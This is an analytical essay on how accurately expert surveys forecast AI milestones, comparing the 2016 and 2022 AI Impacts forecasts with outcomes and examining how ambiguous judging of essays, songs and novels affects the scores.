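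### The 2022 survey

AI Impacts asked about the same tasks again in the summer of 2022. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), the essayist Scott Alexander graded both sets of forecasts and was impressed by the 2016 set. By his count, the 2016 respondents were too early on six tasks and too late on six, and only Angry Birds fell outside the range between their 10% and 90% dates. They had also predicted the history essay for 2023, the year he thought AI managed it.

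He then found that AI had achieved nine tasks earlier than the 2022 respondents expected, and none on time or late. The dates in the table are medians.

| Task | 50% date in 2016 survey | 50% date in 2022 survey | Achieved, according to Alexander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning at poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Grouping images of unseen objects | 2020.5 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Writing simple Python programs | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
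| Learning to sort very long lists | 2021 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Answering factoid questions | 2021 | 2026.5 | 2022 |
| Answering open-ended factual questions | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Answering questions with no settled answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Explaining moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Writing a history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |

No milestone could have been late when Alexander was writing in 2023, because the earliest date in the 2022 survey was 2024, for Angry Birds. The tally of nine early and none late is therefore weaker evidence against the forecasts than it seems.

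Alexander's other count is more telling, because AI achieved eight of the nine tasks before their 10% dates. If the forecasts were well calibrated, AI would reach only about three of all 32 tasks before their 10% dates, even after decades of waiting. (Alexander calls the span from the 10% date to the 90% date a 90% confidence interval, but with good calibration it would contain only 80% of outcomes.)

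The eight mistakes are not independent, since Alexander credits five of the nine achievements to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released three months after the survey closed. Three others (poker, image grouping and Python) were complete before the survey began, so respondents' answers about them reflect knowledge of AI at the time more than forecasting ability.

Alexander's count may also slightly overstate the accuracy of the 2022 respondents. In his table for the 2016 survey, he lists AI as having transcribed speech in 2022 and rebuilt a video scene from a new angle in 2021, but in his table for the 2022 survey he marks both tasks as not achieved. The 2022 respondents had forecast both for 2027, so counting them as achieved would raise the number of tasks achieved earlier than forecast to eleven.

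### Whether the respondents misunderstood the questions

The poker forecast is the clearest error. In 2019 a program called Pluribus beat professional players, including a World Series of Poker champion, at Texas hold 'em, and all three judges agreed that this met the milestone. Three years later the median respondent still expected AI to need another five years to reach it.

In the forecasters' defence, the question may have misled them. Someone who sees an already completed task on a list of future milestones may assume that the intended task is harder. Respondents could answer zero, and a few did, but others may have doubted that they had understood the question.

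Alexander raises this objection himself and uses the five ChatGPT tasks to test it. No AI system had publicly done them when the survey closed, so respondents had no reason to suspect a trick. The right answer was about three months, but the median answers were five, four, five, ten and nine years. These resemble the answers for tasks that turned out to be difficult, which suggests that confusion over completed tasks was not the main problem.

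The test is harsh, however, because few people outside OpenAI could have known how close ChatGPT was. The respondents' answers were badly wrong but may have been reasonable given what was public in the summer of 2022. Their answer on poker is harder to excuse, because Pluribus had been public for three years.

Respondents also predicted the order of the tasks poorly. Alexander puts the correlation between how soon they expected a task and whether AI had done it at only 0.1 to 0.2, depending on the method. They again expected Angry Birds first. The low correlation is consistent with the recalculated 2016 scores, which also showed weak discrimination between tasks. Good calibration had hidden that weakness in 2016, but the 2022 forecasts were poorly calibrated too.

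Grace and colleagues, who ran the survey, wrote in 2024 that there are signs the respondents "are not accurate forecasters across the range of questions we ask". When people give very different dates for the same event, most of them must be wrong. Grace and colleagues add that averages of many noisy guesses can still be fairly accurate, and the overall pace of the 2016 forecasts supports this.

### Dates or distances

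Alexander suspects that the two panels were about equally good at forecasting and that the first one was lucky. He thinks respondents choose a distance from the present based on how hard the task sounds, rather than working out a year. They choose about three years for an easy task, five to ten for a moderately hard one, and about fifty for a very hard one.

He compares this with Platt's Law, named after Charles Platt, who observed that forecasts always put transformative AI about thirty years away. People who give a number of years like this are expressing an attitude, such as "difficult but not impossible", which can stay the same as the years pass. If people say "six years" in both 2016 and 2022, and AI first manages the task in 2023, the earlier forecast looks much better than the later one, even though both groups reasoned in the same way.

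The two surveys provide a test. If respondents had settled views about dates, the dates should have stayed put between 2016 and 2022. If they always gave the same distance, each date should have moved six years later. Alexander found a median move of three years, halfway between the two. (The mean was only about one year, because three dates moved much earlier: publishable mathematical theorems by 29 years, the Putnam competition by 24 and a bestseller by 14.)

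The three-year move is not typical of individual tasks, as only two moved by exactly three years. Most respondents seem to have answered in round numbers. The median wait was exactly five or ten years for 19 of the 32 tasks in 2016, and for 22 in 2022. Five tasks had the same round wait in both surveys, so their dates moved by the full six years, as Alexander's reading predicts. Eight others went from ten years to five, so their dates moved by only one year. The median wait across all the tasks also fell from ten years to five, close to the six-year fall expected if the dates had stayed the same.

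Even a consistent forecaster should also move their dates somewhat. Suppose someone in 2016 gave the median answers for folding laundry, with a 50% chance at 5.5 years and a 90% chance at ten. A straight line between these points gives 54% by year six. If nobody can build the robot by then, the forecaster has to rule out that 54% and rescale the remaining 46% to 100%. Half of that 46% falls before about 8.6 years, when the original curve reaches 77%. The date for an even chance therefore moves three years later, even though the forecaster still uses the original curve.

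This accounts for a little over half of the 5.5-year change in the median forecast for laundry. For assembling LEGO sets, the same calculation predicts a change of 1.1 years, and the median moved by one year. Alexander's halfway result therefore overstates how much respondents were just forecasting the same number of years ahead. It still describes some tasks well, and this kind of updating cannot explain the poker forecast, which moved eight years later after AI had mastered the game.

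#### What happened in 2023 and 2024

The third survey came fourteen months after the second, and Grace and colleagues found that the average task date had moved one year earlier. The average wait had therefore shrunk by more than two years. If respondents had still expected each task to be a fixed number of years away, their dates would have moved a little over a year later. Dates moved earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks and later for 11.

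AI Impacts singled out the task of writing a *New York Times* bestseller. In 2016, the median forecast was that AI would take thirty years to do it. The expected wait has since fallen by more than half, and the forecast date has moved to about 2030.

The evidence was less clear when Grace and colleagues tested each task separately, using trimmed means, which leave out the most extreme answers. The predicted wait until AI had an even chance of being able to do the task fell for 27 of the 32 tasks. However, the change was statistically significant at the usual 5% level for only seven, and none of those would remain significant after a strict correction for running 32 tests. The results are fairly convincing evidence that the predicted waits generally got shorter, but not of how much the wait changed for any one task.

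For the completed tasks, the answers changed surprisingly little between 2022 and 2023. The trimmed mean fell by about one year for poker, which could easily be chance, and by 1.2 years for the history essay. The median waits in 2022 had been five years for poker and three for the essay. By October 2023 ChatGPT had been public for almost a year, so people who thought it could write the essay should have answered zero. Either many respondents disagreed that it could, or they hesitated to call a listed milestone finished. The second explanation would mean that the objection Alexander thought he had answered still applies, at least to this later survey.

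Portfolio's account of the fourth round, from December 2024, covers the general questions but not the individual tasks. The general forecasts have not stayed a fixed number of years away either. If respondents had still put high-level machine intelligence 45 years away, as they did in 2016, their most recent date would have been about 2069 instead of 2042.

Alexander's reading could still be right if the number of years people prefer to give depends on the mood of the field. After ChatGPT, "five years" may have become the natural answer for a task that had previously sounded ten years away. This is plausible but much harder to test, because a change of mood and a real change of mind would produce the same answers.

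### The ten-year point

The 2016 forecasts reached their tenth year in mid-2026. In the fixed-probabilities half of the sample, the median 50% date was mid-2026 or earlier for 28 of the 32 tasks. The other four were deciphering a newly discovered language, writing a bestseller, winning the Putnam competition and proving publishable theorems. Pooling both halves into averaged curves lowers the count from 28 to 20.

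The experts did not expect AI to have achieved all 28 tasks. They gave fifteen of them exactly a 50% chance at ten years, so AI should have achieved about half of those fifteen. The interpolated probabilities for all 32 tasks add up to about 18 expected achievements, compared with the ten that Levermore had counted by early 2023.

The outcomes of the same fifteen tasks cannot affect the ten-year Brier score, because a forecast of 50% has a squared error of 0.25 whether or not the task is achieved. For example, the experts' score would not change if a two-legged robot beat the fastest human runners over five kilometres of city streets.

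Four more tasks had reached 90% and were on Levermore's list of achievements. The remaining 13 could put the ten-year score anywhere from 0.14, which would be very good, to 0.39, which would be terrible. The score depends most on the five that the experts gave 90% but Levermore had not counted as achieved, and on the four with the distant dates.

#### Mathematics

The theorem task requires a system to "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish, and to come up with the theorems itself. In 2016, the median date by which forecasters gave this a 50% chance of happening was 2066. The median was 2037 in 2022, and the combined forecast in 2023 was 2045.

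On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released, *The Next Web* reported that month. Many come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that the announcement refers to "future releases".

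Producing hundreds of papers at once, with more to follow, is good evidence that the task can be done "routinely". The Lean proofs support the correctness of many results, but it is less certain how many of the papers a top journal would accept and how far the model chose its own theorems. OpenAI also had an interest in presenting the work well, and mathematicians had had only a day or so to examine it. Still, feasibility does not require a journal to have accepted a paper, so a strict scorer might already have to count the task as achieved.

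If so, it arrived forty years before its 50% date but almost exactly at its 10% date of mid-2026, so the 2016 respondents had considered this outcome possible but unlikely. The Putnam forecast would look worse, with a 10% date of 2031 and a 50% date of 2051. Putnam problems have known solutions that strong students can find within a few hours, so a system that routinely proves new publishable theorems could presumably match the best entrants.

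The 2022 respondents forecast the Putnam task much more accurately than the 2016 respondents did, because they moved its date to 2027. Alexander wrote too early to give them credit for that. He treated three of the 32 dates as outliers because they had moved much earlier, and two of those three were for the mathematical tasks.

#### Games and laundry

The 2016 respondents, however, gave AI a 90% chance of reaching the Angry Birds milestone by mid-2022, and the StarCraft 2 and laundry-folding milestones by mid-2026. In 2023, Levermore and Alexander both judged that AI had reached none of the three.

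These tasks have clearer criteria than most on the list, but they are still hard to score. The StarCraft question lets the system see only a video of the screen, so a program that reads the game's internal data would not qualify. Labs have little money or prestige to gain from Angry Birds, so a champion program may well be feasible with the far better models of 2026 even if nobody has built one. Lack of incentive would be a weaker explanation for the absence of a laundry-folding robot, because one that folded as well and as fast as a store employee would have obvious commercial value.

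Each 90% forecast that fails adds 0.025 to the overall score, and so does each 10% forecast that comes true. Suppose all three of these tasks were still infeasible in mid-2026 and both mathematical tasks were feasible. Even with the best possible outcomes for every other forecast, the experts' ten-year score would be at least 0.268, which is worse than if they had answered 50% to everything.

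## How to tell whether AI has done a subjective task

Success is much harder to judge for essays, songs and novels than for proofs, matches and folded shirts. Two careful people can read the same essay and disagree about whether AI has reached the milestone, because the task description doesn't specify who judges the work, whose work it has to match, how many attempts the system gets, whether the judge knows that AI made it, how much a human may edit it, or whether one success is enough.

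### The history essay

In the wording that Grace and colleagues published, the history essay must get high grades and "pass plagiarism detectors". Their example was a question about how the whaling industry affected the industrial revolution.

Teachers disagreed about ChatGPT's history essays from the start. For Harker Aquila's *How Smart is ChatGPT?* (2023), student journalists gave the chatbot a past US history exam question. The history teacher James Tate passed the answer, although he found the order of its points a little odd. Another teacher gave two of ChatGPT's history essays no more than 9 out of 20.

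The choice of judge also affected GPT-4's grades in Slow Boring's *ChatGPT goes to Harvard*. A student collected grades for essays that GPT-4 had written for first-year college courses. The essays received three As, an A−, a B, a B− and a pass. The article originally included a C for expository writing, but the editors deleted it because the graduate student who graded that essay did not teach the course. The deletion raised GPT-4's grade average from 3.34 to 3.57.

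"High grades" isn't a fixed standard either. The laundry task is to match the median store employee, but the essay task doesn't specify a school or class. An essay that earns an A in one classroom may earn a B in another, where the teacher is used to stronger work. If pupils start handing in essays written with AI, teachers may expect more, and the same essay could then get a lower grade.

Whether an AI passes can depend on how many attempts it gets. Suppose one in five of a chatbot's essays would get a high grade. A scorer who allows one attempt will usually see it fail, but a scorer who allows ten and counts the best will see at least one high grade about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89). However, someone has to pick the best of the ten, and a student who can do that well is already contributing to the essay.

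Tate knew that he was grading a chatbot. A teacher who knows this might look harder for mistakes, or might be more forgiving. The survey's milestone also requires the essay to pass plagiarism detectors. In 2016 that phrase suggested software that looks for copied passages, but schools now also use software that looks for signs of AI writing. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) tested one such program, Pangram, on short pieces of fiction. Pangram flagged 97% of those that chatbots had written from a prompt. If essays are similar, and if AI detectors count as plagiarism detectors, an ordinary ChatGPT essay would usually fail this condition whatever its grade.

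Human editing matters most when a system is nearly good enough. Education Week (2022) reported on teachers who tried GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, in the summer before ChatGPT came out. One found that its essay used examples from the book, as she had asked, but did not cite them properly. She would have let students use GPT-3 only as a starting point. A student could have corrected the citations in a few minutes, and the survey question doesn't specify whether the corrected essay would still be the AI's work.

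One success might be enough, because the task is to write "an essay", whereas the theorem task requires a system to prove theorems "routinely". Four of GPT-4's six letter grades were A− or better, so GPT-4 passes if it needs only one high grade or a majority of high grades, but not if it needs a high grade nearly every time.

Levermore ruled that AI had not met the essay milestone because he had found no public case of an essay written entirely by ChatGPT getting high marks, and he thought somebody would have reported one. Alexander, who calls this kind of grading "hard and subjective", ruled that it had. Their views are closer than these rulings suggest, because Levermore later accepted that Microsoft's Bing chatbot could write such an essay, but it had arrived just after his February 2023 cut-off. By late 2026, AI would fail few readings of the milestone other than a strict one about AI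 detectors.

### What one ruling does to a score

This disagreement over a few weeks in 2023 is enough to put the 2016 panel behind the base-rate forecast, and at least one other ruling affects the scores as much as the one on the essay. Levermore first ruled that AI had achieved the StarCraft milestone but not the milestone of explaining moves in a computer game, then reversed both rulings after readers challenged him. The table shows how these and two other possible rulings change the scores if his remaining rulings stay the same.

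| Rulings | Tasks achieved | Panel's score | Base-rate score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levermore's first: StarCraft yes, explaining moves no | 10 | 0.1875 | 0.2148 |
| Levermore's final: StarCraft no, explaining moves yes | 10 | 0.2125 | 0.2148 |
| Final, but essay yes | 11 | 0.2375 | 0.2256 |
| Final, but Python no | 9 | 0.1875 | 0.2021 |

Before the reversals, the panel was clearly more accurate than the base-rate forecast. Afterwards, the two were equally accurate. The whole change comes from the task of explaining moves, which the panel had given a 10% chance. The panel gave StarCraft a 50% chance, so its error on that task is the same whether or not AI is judged to have done it.

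The milestone requires an AI to explain its moves in any game that a machine can play well, with explanations that feel "concise and complete to a layman". Levermore's evidence on this was informal. A reader told him that ChatGPT had explained its moves in a game of chess until it started making impossible ones. Levermore then played Scrabble with it and found its explanations good. He was the only judge, knew he was judging an AI, and tested very few games.

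Wording also caused trouble for the StarCraft milestone, which looks much more objective. AlphaStar, a program by the AI company DeepMind, had beaten professional players and ranked above 99.8% of human players, but it had not shown that it could beat the very best ones half the time. Whether it met the milestone depends on whether "the best human players" means professionals in general or the few at the top. Levermore first used the reading that was easier to meet, then the harder one.

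The Python task is ambiguous in a similar way. The system must write a program that sorts a list, and respondents were told to suppose that it is given only a definition of a sorted list and some examples of lists being sorted. A language model trained on public code has also been given many finished sorting programs. Levermore counted the task as achieved, which is right if "only" refers just to what the user types in, but not if it also covers the training data.

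None of the rulings in the table is unreasonable, so these data can't show whether the panel did better than the base-rate forecast. The panel had given most of the tasks about a 10% chance, so it looks worse under a generous scorer, who counts more of them as achieved, and better under a strict one.

The same thing can happen to forecasts that a single person writes with scoring in mind. Brundage (2018), in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, graded his own predictions about AI and got a Brier score of 0.22. He had given a 60% chance to progress in StarCraft through deep learning, the neural-network method behind most modern AI, and added that he expected one of the top three programs in an annual tournament to use it. The program that used it came fourth. The forecast was false if the tournament result was a requirement, but arguably true if it was only an example of progress. Brundage counted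 it as false, and counting it as true would have improved his score by about 0.02.

Whether his forecasts of scores on Atari video games came true depended even more on how he read them. He ruled that three had, mainly because a new system had reached a median score of 434%, where 100% is the level of a professional game tester. But that system used much more computing power than earlier ones. Marc Bellemare, an expert whom Brundage consulted, thought none of the three would be true if systems were compared at equal computing power. Ruling all three false would raise Brundage's forecasting score to about 0.31, which is worse than he would have got by answering 50% every time.

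The number of attempts also mattered for measured results. Brundage gave a 70% chance that AI would greatly exceed human level at the game Montezuma's Revenge. One run of a 2016 system had already done so, but the researchers couldn't reproduce it reliably. Brundage had not specified whether the best run or the average would count, and he ruled the forecast false.

Adding "on average over all runs" or "with the same computing power" would have settled these disputes. Brundage's forecast of "impressive" progress in transfer learning, in which a system applies what it has learned on one task to another, was harder to make precise. He had tried to define "impressive", for instance by the votes of ten experts chosen by someone else. In the end he asked one expert, who estimated what the others would think.

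### Blind tests of songs

In a blind test, researchers settle some of the six choices in advance by picking the judges and the comparison works, and they hide who made each work. The remaining choices can still determine the result.

*Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this kind with songs. The researchers took AI songs that users of Suno, a service that turns written prompts into music, had shared on Reddit. The human songs came from independent artists and dated from 2019 or earlier, before such services existed. Each listener heard four pairs of one AI song and one human song, and had to identify the AI song in each pair. The researchers paired songs at random for two of the pairs and matched them by genre and sound for the other two.

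The analysis covers 308 listeners. When they picked one song in a pair as the AI's, they were right 53% of the time for random pairs, which is no better than guessing. They were right 66% of the time for matched pairs and 75% for matched pairs with lyrics. These figures exclude the 43% of answers in which listeners thought both songs or neither came from AI, or could not decide.

Similar songs were easier to tell apart because an artificial-sounding voice stands out when two songs are alike in most other ways. If the songs differ in everything, a listener can't easily tell which differences come from the AI. The Taylor Swift milestone requires experienced listeners to compare closely matched songs with lyrics, so the 75% figure is a better guide to it than the 53% one. The 75% figure suggests that the AI songs in the test, all from before March 2025, would have failed.

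People who had played an instrument for more than ten years did better than beginners, and so did people who knew about AI music services. Formal musical education did not improve the results. A scorer who chooses "experienced listeners" by their formal education could therefore reach a different verdict from one who chooses them by years of playing.

The researchers also excluded anyone who failed to recognise the opening of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony and identify the obviously artificial song paired with it. Of the 504 people who reached this check, 337 passed. The check removed inattentive listeners, but those who remained were probably better at spotting AI than the public is.

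AI has done better in other tests. *Melody or Machine* (2025) describes a blind online contest in which listeners compared songs for realism, and songs from several AI systems beat human ones. Songs the researchers had collected from Udio, a rival of Suno, had an Elo rating of 1,093, while Udio songs from an older collection had a rating of 887. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means the newer songs would win about 77% of direct comparisons. How human a system's songs sound therefore also depends on the version and the choice of songs.

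*Mathematical Foundations of Polyphonic Music Generation via Structural Inductive Bias* (2026) reports that 20 people with at least eleven years of musical education compared one piece by Beethoven with one by the paper's model. Nine thought Beethoven's piece was the human one, nine chose the model's, and two were unsure. The paper presents this as strong evidence that experts can't tell the two apart. But a nine-to-nine split is compatible with nearly three in four experts being able to choose correctly. Showing that experts can't tell the model's music from a human's would take many more judges and more than one pair of pieces.

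The most widely quoted number comes from a survey that the streaming company Deezer ran with the polling firm Ipsos. Music Times' *How AI-Generated Songs Are Changing the Music Landscape and Challenging Musicians* (2026) reports that 97% of listeners in a blind test could not distinguish AI music from human music. People who guess between two options are right half of the time, so 97% can't be the error rate for single songs. Listeners must have had to do something harder, such as label several songs correctly in a row, so the figure can't be compared with the 53% and 66% above.

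Figueiredo and colleagues cite recent studies in which participants often could not tell AI poems and pictures from human ones, a result similar to that for the random pairs of songs.

### Blind tests of fiction

The best evidence for fiction comes from the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues. They asked 28 writers, nearly all from leading US creative writing programmes, to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors, including the Nobel laureates Han Kang and Annie Ernaux. They gave the same instructions to three AI models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They also fine-tuned ChatGPT for 30 of the authors by training it further on each author's complete works.

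The same 28 writers then compared AI and human passages, as did 516 college-educated readers recruited online. Neither group knew which passages were AI-written, and the writers never judged their own. The table gives the approximate chance that a reader chose the AI passage.

| AI passage and question | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted AI: closer to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
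| Prompted AI: better writing | 27% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned AI: closer to the author's style | 74% | 80% |
| Fine-tuned AI: better writing | 58% | 70% |

(Chakrabarty and colleagues mainly report odds ratios, which look more dramatic. Their ratio of 8.16 for style among trained writers compares the odds of choosing the AI passage with the odds of choosing the human one. It corresponds to 74%, not to the 89% that "eight to one" would suggest.)

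For prompted AI, the result depends on the judge. General readers thought it wrote better than the trained writers, and the trained writers thought it wrote much worse. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, analysed the explanations that readers gave in the same experiment, with a smaller group of 131 general readers. The general readers mostly mentioned flow, clarity and whether a passage was easy to follow, while the trained writers discussed narrative voice, imagery and the characters' inner lives. After the AI was fine-tuned, both groups preferred its writing.

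The way researchers count votes can also make a moderate preference look stronger. Chakrabarty and Dhillon report that experts preferred human writing to prompted AI in 82.7% of cases, but the table implies about 73%. The difference may be because they counted the majority vote among three judges. If three readers each choose the human passage 73.5% of the time and vote independently, the majority chooses it 82.7% of the time. The same calculation turns the 58% for fine-tuned AI into 62%, the other figure they report.

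Even a blind test doesn't always hide whether AI wrote a passage. Trained writers were less likely to choose passages that Pangram, an AI detector, scored as more likely to be AI writing. They may have recognised the style, or just disliked the clichés that often come with it. Pangram flagged only 3% of the passages written by fine-tuned AI, and for these the effect largely disappeared.

The comparison has two limits. The trained writers were imitating somebody else's style, so beating their imitation of Han Kang does not show that a machine can match Han Kang. The instructions also specified the content of each passage in detail, so neither the humans nor the machines had to invent a story from scratch. However, the results may understate what AI could do by late 2026, because the models tested date from 2024 and much stronger ones were available by then.

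#### What happens when judges learn that AI wrote it

Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers after telling them which of their preferred passages came from AI. Many lost confidence in their ability to recognise good writing. Some questioned the criteria they had used, and some decided that the process and intention behind writing mattered more than the quality of the text.

These interviews suggest that a label can change what the judge is grading, though they don't measure how much it lowers a grade. A reader who values human intention can, without contradiction, call a passage the better of two and still say it isn't good writing. A milestone that requires a "good" story needs a blind judge if "good" refers only to the text. If "good" also covers how the text came about, the judge has to know that history. Researchers face the same choice with music. *Perception of AI-Generated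 Music* (2025) distinguishes listening tests in which people know who made the music, don't know, or are told something false about it.

### Hit songs and bestsellers

Tasks decided by public reception seem to avoid these problems, because a chart position is a number. The survey's top-forty song has to be a complete audio file, and the half of the 2016 panel that answered in years gave AI an even chance of producing one by mid-2026.

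AI music came close to that level on schedule. In late 2025 "Walk My Walk", by an apparently artificial act called Breaking Rust, reached number one on Billboard's chart for digital sales of country songs, according to TRT World's *AI-generated country song tops US digital sales chart*. That chart is small, and the song reached number one with roughly 3,000 sales, according to the trade blog AI Musicpreneur. In April 2026 "Celebrate Me", by an AI artist called IngaRose, topped the US and global iTunes charts, according to Pulse Nigeria's *AI-generated song tops global iTunes chart* (2026).

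The Hot 100, Billboard's main singles chart, is a much harder test. Stereogum's *Treblo Appears To Confirm Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Is The First AI-Generated Hot* (2026) reported in August that an executive at the company Treblo had seemingly confirmed that "Rubberz", a hit for the Los Angeles rapper Fenix Flexin, was AI-generated. If so, it was the first such song on the chart. A song can be on the Hot 100 without reaching the top forty, so on a strict reading "Rubberz" doesn't by itself establish the milestone.

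The song may also have charted for reasons other than quality. Stereogum called it "genuinely terrible". Fenix Flexin already had an audience as a member of the group Shoreline Mafia, and months of argument about whether the song was AI-generated gave people another reason to listen.

Suno generates 7 million songs a day, or about 2.5 billion a year, according to a company pitch deck cited by Music Times. With that many attempts, a system that almost never writes a good song could still produce a handful of hits, provided that people can find the good ones. Humans also contribute more than the headlines suggest. Telisha Jones, who created the AI singer Xania Monet, writes the lyrics herself and uses Suno for the music, Pulse Nigeria reports. Xania Monet reached number 21 on Billboard's gospel chart, but a scorer who requires the system to write the whole song should not count that.

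Some of the listeners may also be software. In *This AI country singer just became Billboard's number one*, Thubron cites Deezer's estimate that seven in ten streams of AI songs on its platform were fraudulent, with software playing the songs to earn royalties. A high stream count is therefore weaker evidence that people chose to listen, though the estimate doesn't show that any particular hit was fraudulent.

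#### The charts change their rules

The charts have also changed since 2016. In October 2025 Billboard began removing older hits from the Hot 100 sooner, and ten songs left the chart in the first week, according to KPBS's *After months of the same songs on the Hot 100* (2025). Each removal frees a place for a newer song, so a song can now reach a higher position with the same number of listeners.

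Rules about AI could have a much larger effect. The international record industry body IFPI announced principles for AI recordings in official charts on 30 July 2026, according to Interspace Music's *IFPI Sets Global AI Chart Rules* (2026). The Australian industry association ARIA (2026) applied them from the end of August. ARIA bars songs made wholly by AI and admits those in which AI has only a supporting role. In an ARIA example cited in RouteNote's *Can AI-Generated Music Enter the Charts?* (2026), an AI lead vocal disqualifies a song, but AI backing vocals behind a human singer may not.

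If the US Top 40 adopted a rule like the one ARIA uses in Australia, a song made entirely by AI couldn't chart, however many people bought it. A song could chart if a human did enough of the work, but then a strict scorer wouldn't count it toward the milestone. Saving Country Music's *Billboard Must Address AI on the Charts NOW* urges Billboard to bar AI songs, give them their own chart or at least label them. RouteNote reports that Luminate, which supplies Billboard's chart data, plans to show its customers such labels later in 2026.

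The survey's wording partly avoids this problem, since the song only has to be "good enough" to reach the top forty and a lab only has to be able to make it. Under that wording, a Hot 100 entry and an iTunes number one make it likely that the milestone was feasible by the middle of 2026, which would make the forecast of an even chance by that date reasonable. But a scorer who accepts this is judging what would have happened with enough promotion, and so loses the main advantage of a countable result. A scorer who requires a confirmed top-forty position for a song made wholly by AI should leave the milestone open.

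#### The novel

The bestseller task has the same problems. Like a pop chart, a bestseller list reflects fame and marketing, and readers may not buy a book if they learn that no human wrote it.

The evidence that AI can write a book of this kind is much weaker than the evidence for songs. The passages in the fiction experiment had at most 450 words, and a 100,000-word novel is more than 200 times as long. Chakrabarty and colleagues wrote in 2025 that a language model could not yet control plot, themes and quality over thousands of words without help, though they expected that to change soon. They noted that AI-generated books were already popular on Amazon's Kindle store, and that companies such as Sudowrite help people write whole books with AI. A human usually steers the work in those cases and joins the pieces.

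They estimate that fine-tuning a model on an author's works and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81, about 0.3% of what the trained writers would have charged for a manuscript of that length. That excludes the human work of turning the raw text into a publishable novel. The milestone may already be feasible if a scorer allows an editor to do that work. But if the system has to produce the finished book alone, winning comparisons of single passages is not enough to show that it can.

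### Whether the dates still mean anything

A date for a subjective task may be meaningless. If each respondent pictured a different essay, the average of their answers does not forecast any particular event, and a scorer can make it right or wrong by choosing an interpretation afterwards. In the 2016 answers that Zhang and colleagues published, 20 people's estimates of when AI would have an even chance of writing the history essay ranged from 1 to 20 years ahead, and 15 people's estimates for the bestseller ranged from 10 to 90. Nobody can tell how much of each range comes from different ideas of the task and how much from different views about AI.

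The opposing argument is that judgement is unavoidable because people want to know about quality. Figueiredo and colleagues point out that art, unlike image recognition or Go, has no single score of correctness. Replacing the judges with a sales figure only substitutes an easier question. A publisher who wants to know whether AI can write a good novel learns little from a sales chart, because famous names and curiosity can affect sales.

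In the fiction experiment, Chakrabarty and colleagues measured agreement between readers with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa ranged from 0.41 to 0.67 among trained writers, so their judgements of quality and style were far from arbitrary, but only from 0.08 to 0.26 among general readers. A large sample of general readers can still give a stable average, but any one reader's verdict is unreliable. The objection to vague milestones is therefore strongest when a single person decides whether AI has done the task, as has happened with most of the survey's tasks, and much weaker when a panel of trained judges decides.

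A vague description also matters less when AI moves quickly from passing the easiest reading to passing the hardest. For the essay this took about a year. Teachers found GPT-3 inadequate in August 2022, and GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, earned mostly As for college work. One year is short compared with the thirteen years between the forecast's 10% and 90% dates, and it affected the Brier score so much only because Levermore's cut-off fell within that year. The pop song is taking longer. AI had a number one on a small sales chart in late 2025, but by October 2026 a scorer could still reasonably refuse to count the top-forty milestone as met.

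## Whether subjective tasks are predicted worse than objective ones

Judges can disagree about whether AI has done a subjective task, so forecasts of these tasks might be less accurate than forecasts of matches or test results. The 2016 survey allows a rough check because Levermore's table gives a median date and a ruling for each of the 32 tasks.

### The 2016 forecasts by kind of task

Eleven of the tasks are mainly subjective: the three translation tasks, phone banking, making a video of a scene from a new angle, reading a text aloud, answering open-ended factual questions, answering questions with no settled answer, writing the history essay, imitating a Taylor Swift song, and explaining moves in a game. The top-forty song and the bestseller depend on public reception. The other 19 are mainly objective.

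Levermore did not compare kinds of task. The figures below are based on his dates and rulings, and on the earlier interpolated probabilities, summed for each group.

| Kind of task | Tasks | Expected | Achieved | Experts' Brier score | Base-rate score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | 11 | 2.3 | 4 | 0.307 | 0.231 |
| Objective | 19 | 6.7 | 6 | 0.186 | 0.216 |
| Public reception | 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.011 | 0 |

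AI achieved nearly twice as many subjective tasks as the experts expected, but slightly fewer objective tasks than they expected. The experts' forecasts were less accurate than the base-rate forecast on subjective tasks and more accurate on objective ones.

This is weak evidence. If the experts' probabilities were right and the tasks were independent, the number of subjective achievements would have a standard deviation of

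√Σ*p*(1 − *p*) ≈ 1.28,

where *p* is the probability for each task. The gap between 4 and 2.3 is about 1.4 standard deviations, and four or more achievements would happen about 16% of the time by chance. The difference in Brier scores is not much more convincing. Eleven tasks picked at random from the 32 would have an average error at least as large roughly one time in eleven.

The tasks are not independent either. Alexander credits ChatGPT with five of the achievements, including three of the four subjective ones (the two kinds of question answering and the explanation of moves), so one surprising product accounts for most of the gap.

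The division into subjective and objective tasks is also open to dispute, and it was made after the outcomes were known. Folding laundry and proving publishable theorems count as objective here, although both depend partly on judgement. The video task counts as subjective but could be objective, since a scorer could compare the computer's new view with real footage from the same angle. The table shows the results if the video task is reclassified, and under two of the alternative rulings discussed earlier.

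| Version | Subjective: expected | Subjective: achieved | Objective: expected | Objective: achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 2.3 | 4 | 6.7 | 6 |
| Video task counted as objective | 2.1 | 3 | 6.8 | 7 |
| Levermore's first rulings | 2.3 | 3 | 6.7 | 7 |
| Essay counted as achieved | 2.3 | 5 | 6.7 | 6 |

Moving a single task halves the gap. The gap shrinks further under Levermore's first rulings, which accepted StarCraft and rejected the explanation of moves. Accepting the essay widens the gap to about two standard deviations.

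Alexander's separate grading of the 2016 forecasts shows the same tendency as the first table. By his dates, AI reached six tasks several years before their 50% dates, and four of the six are subjective. By the end of 2022, five tasks had passed their 50% dates without AI achieving them, and four of those are objective. But he graded the same tasks on much the same evidence, so his results are hardly independent support.

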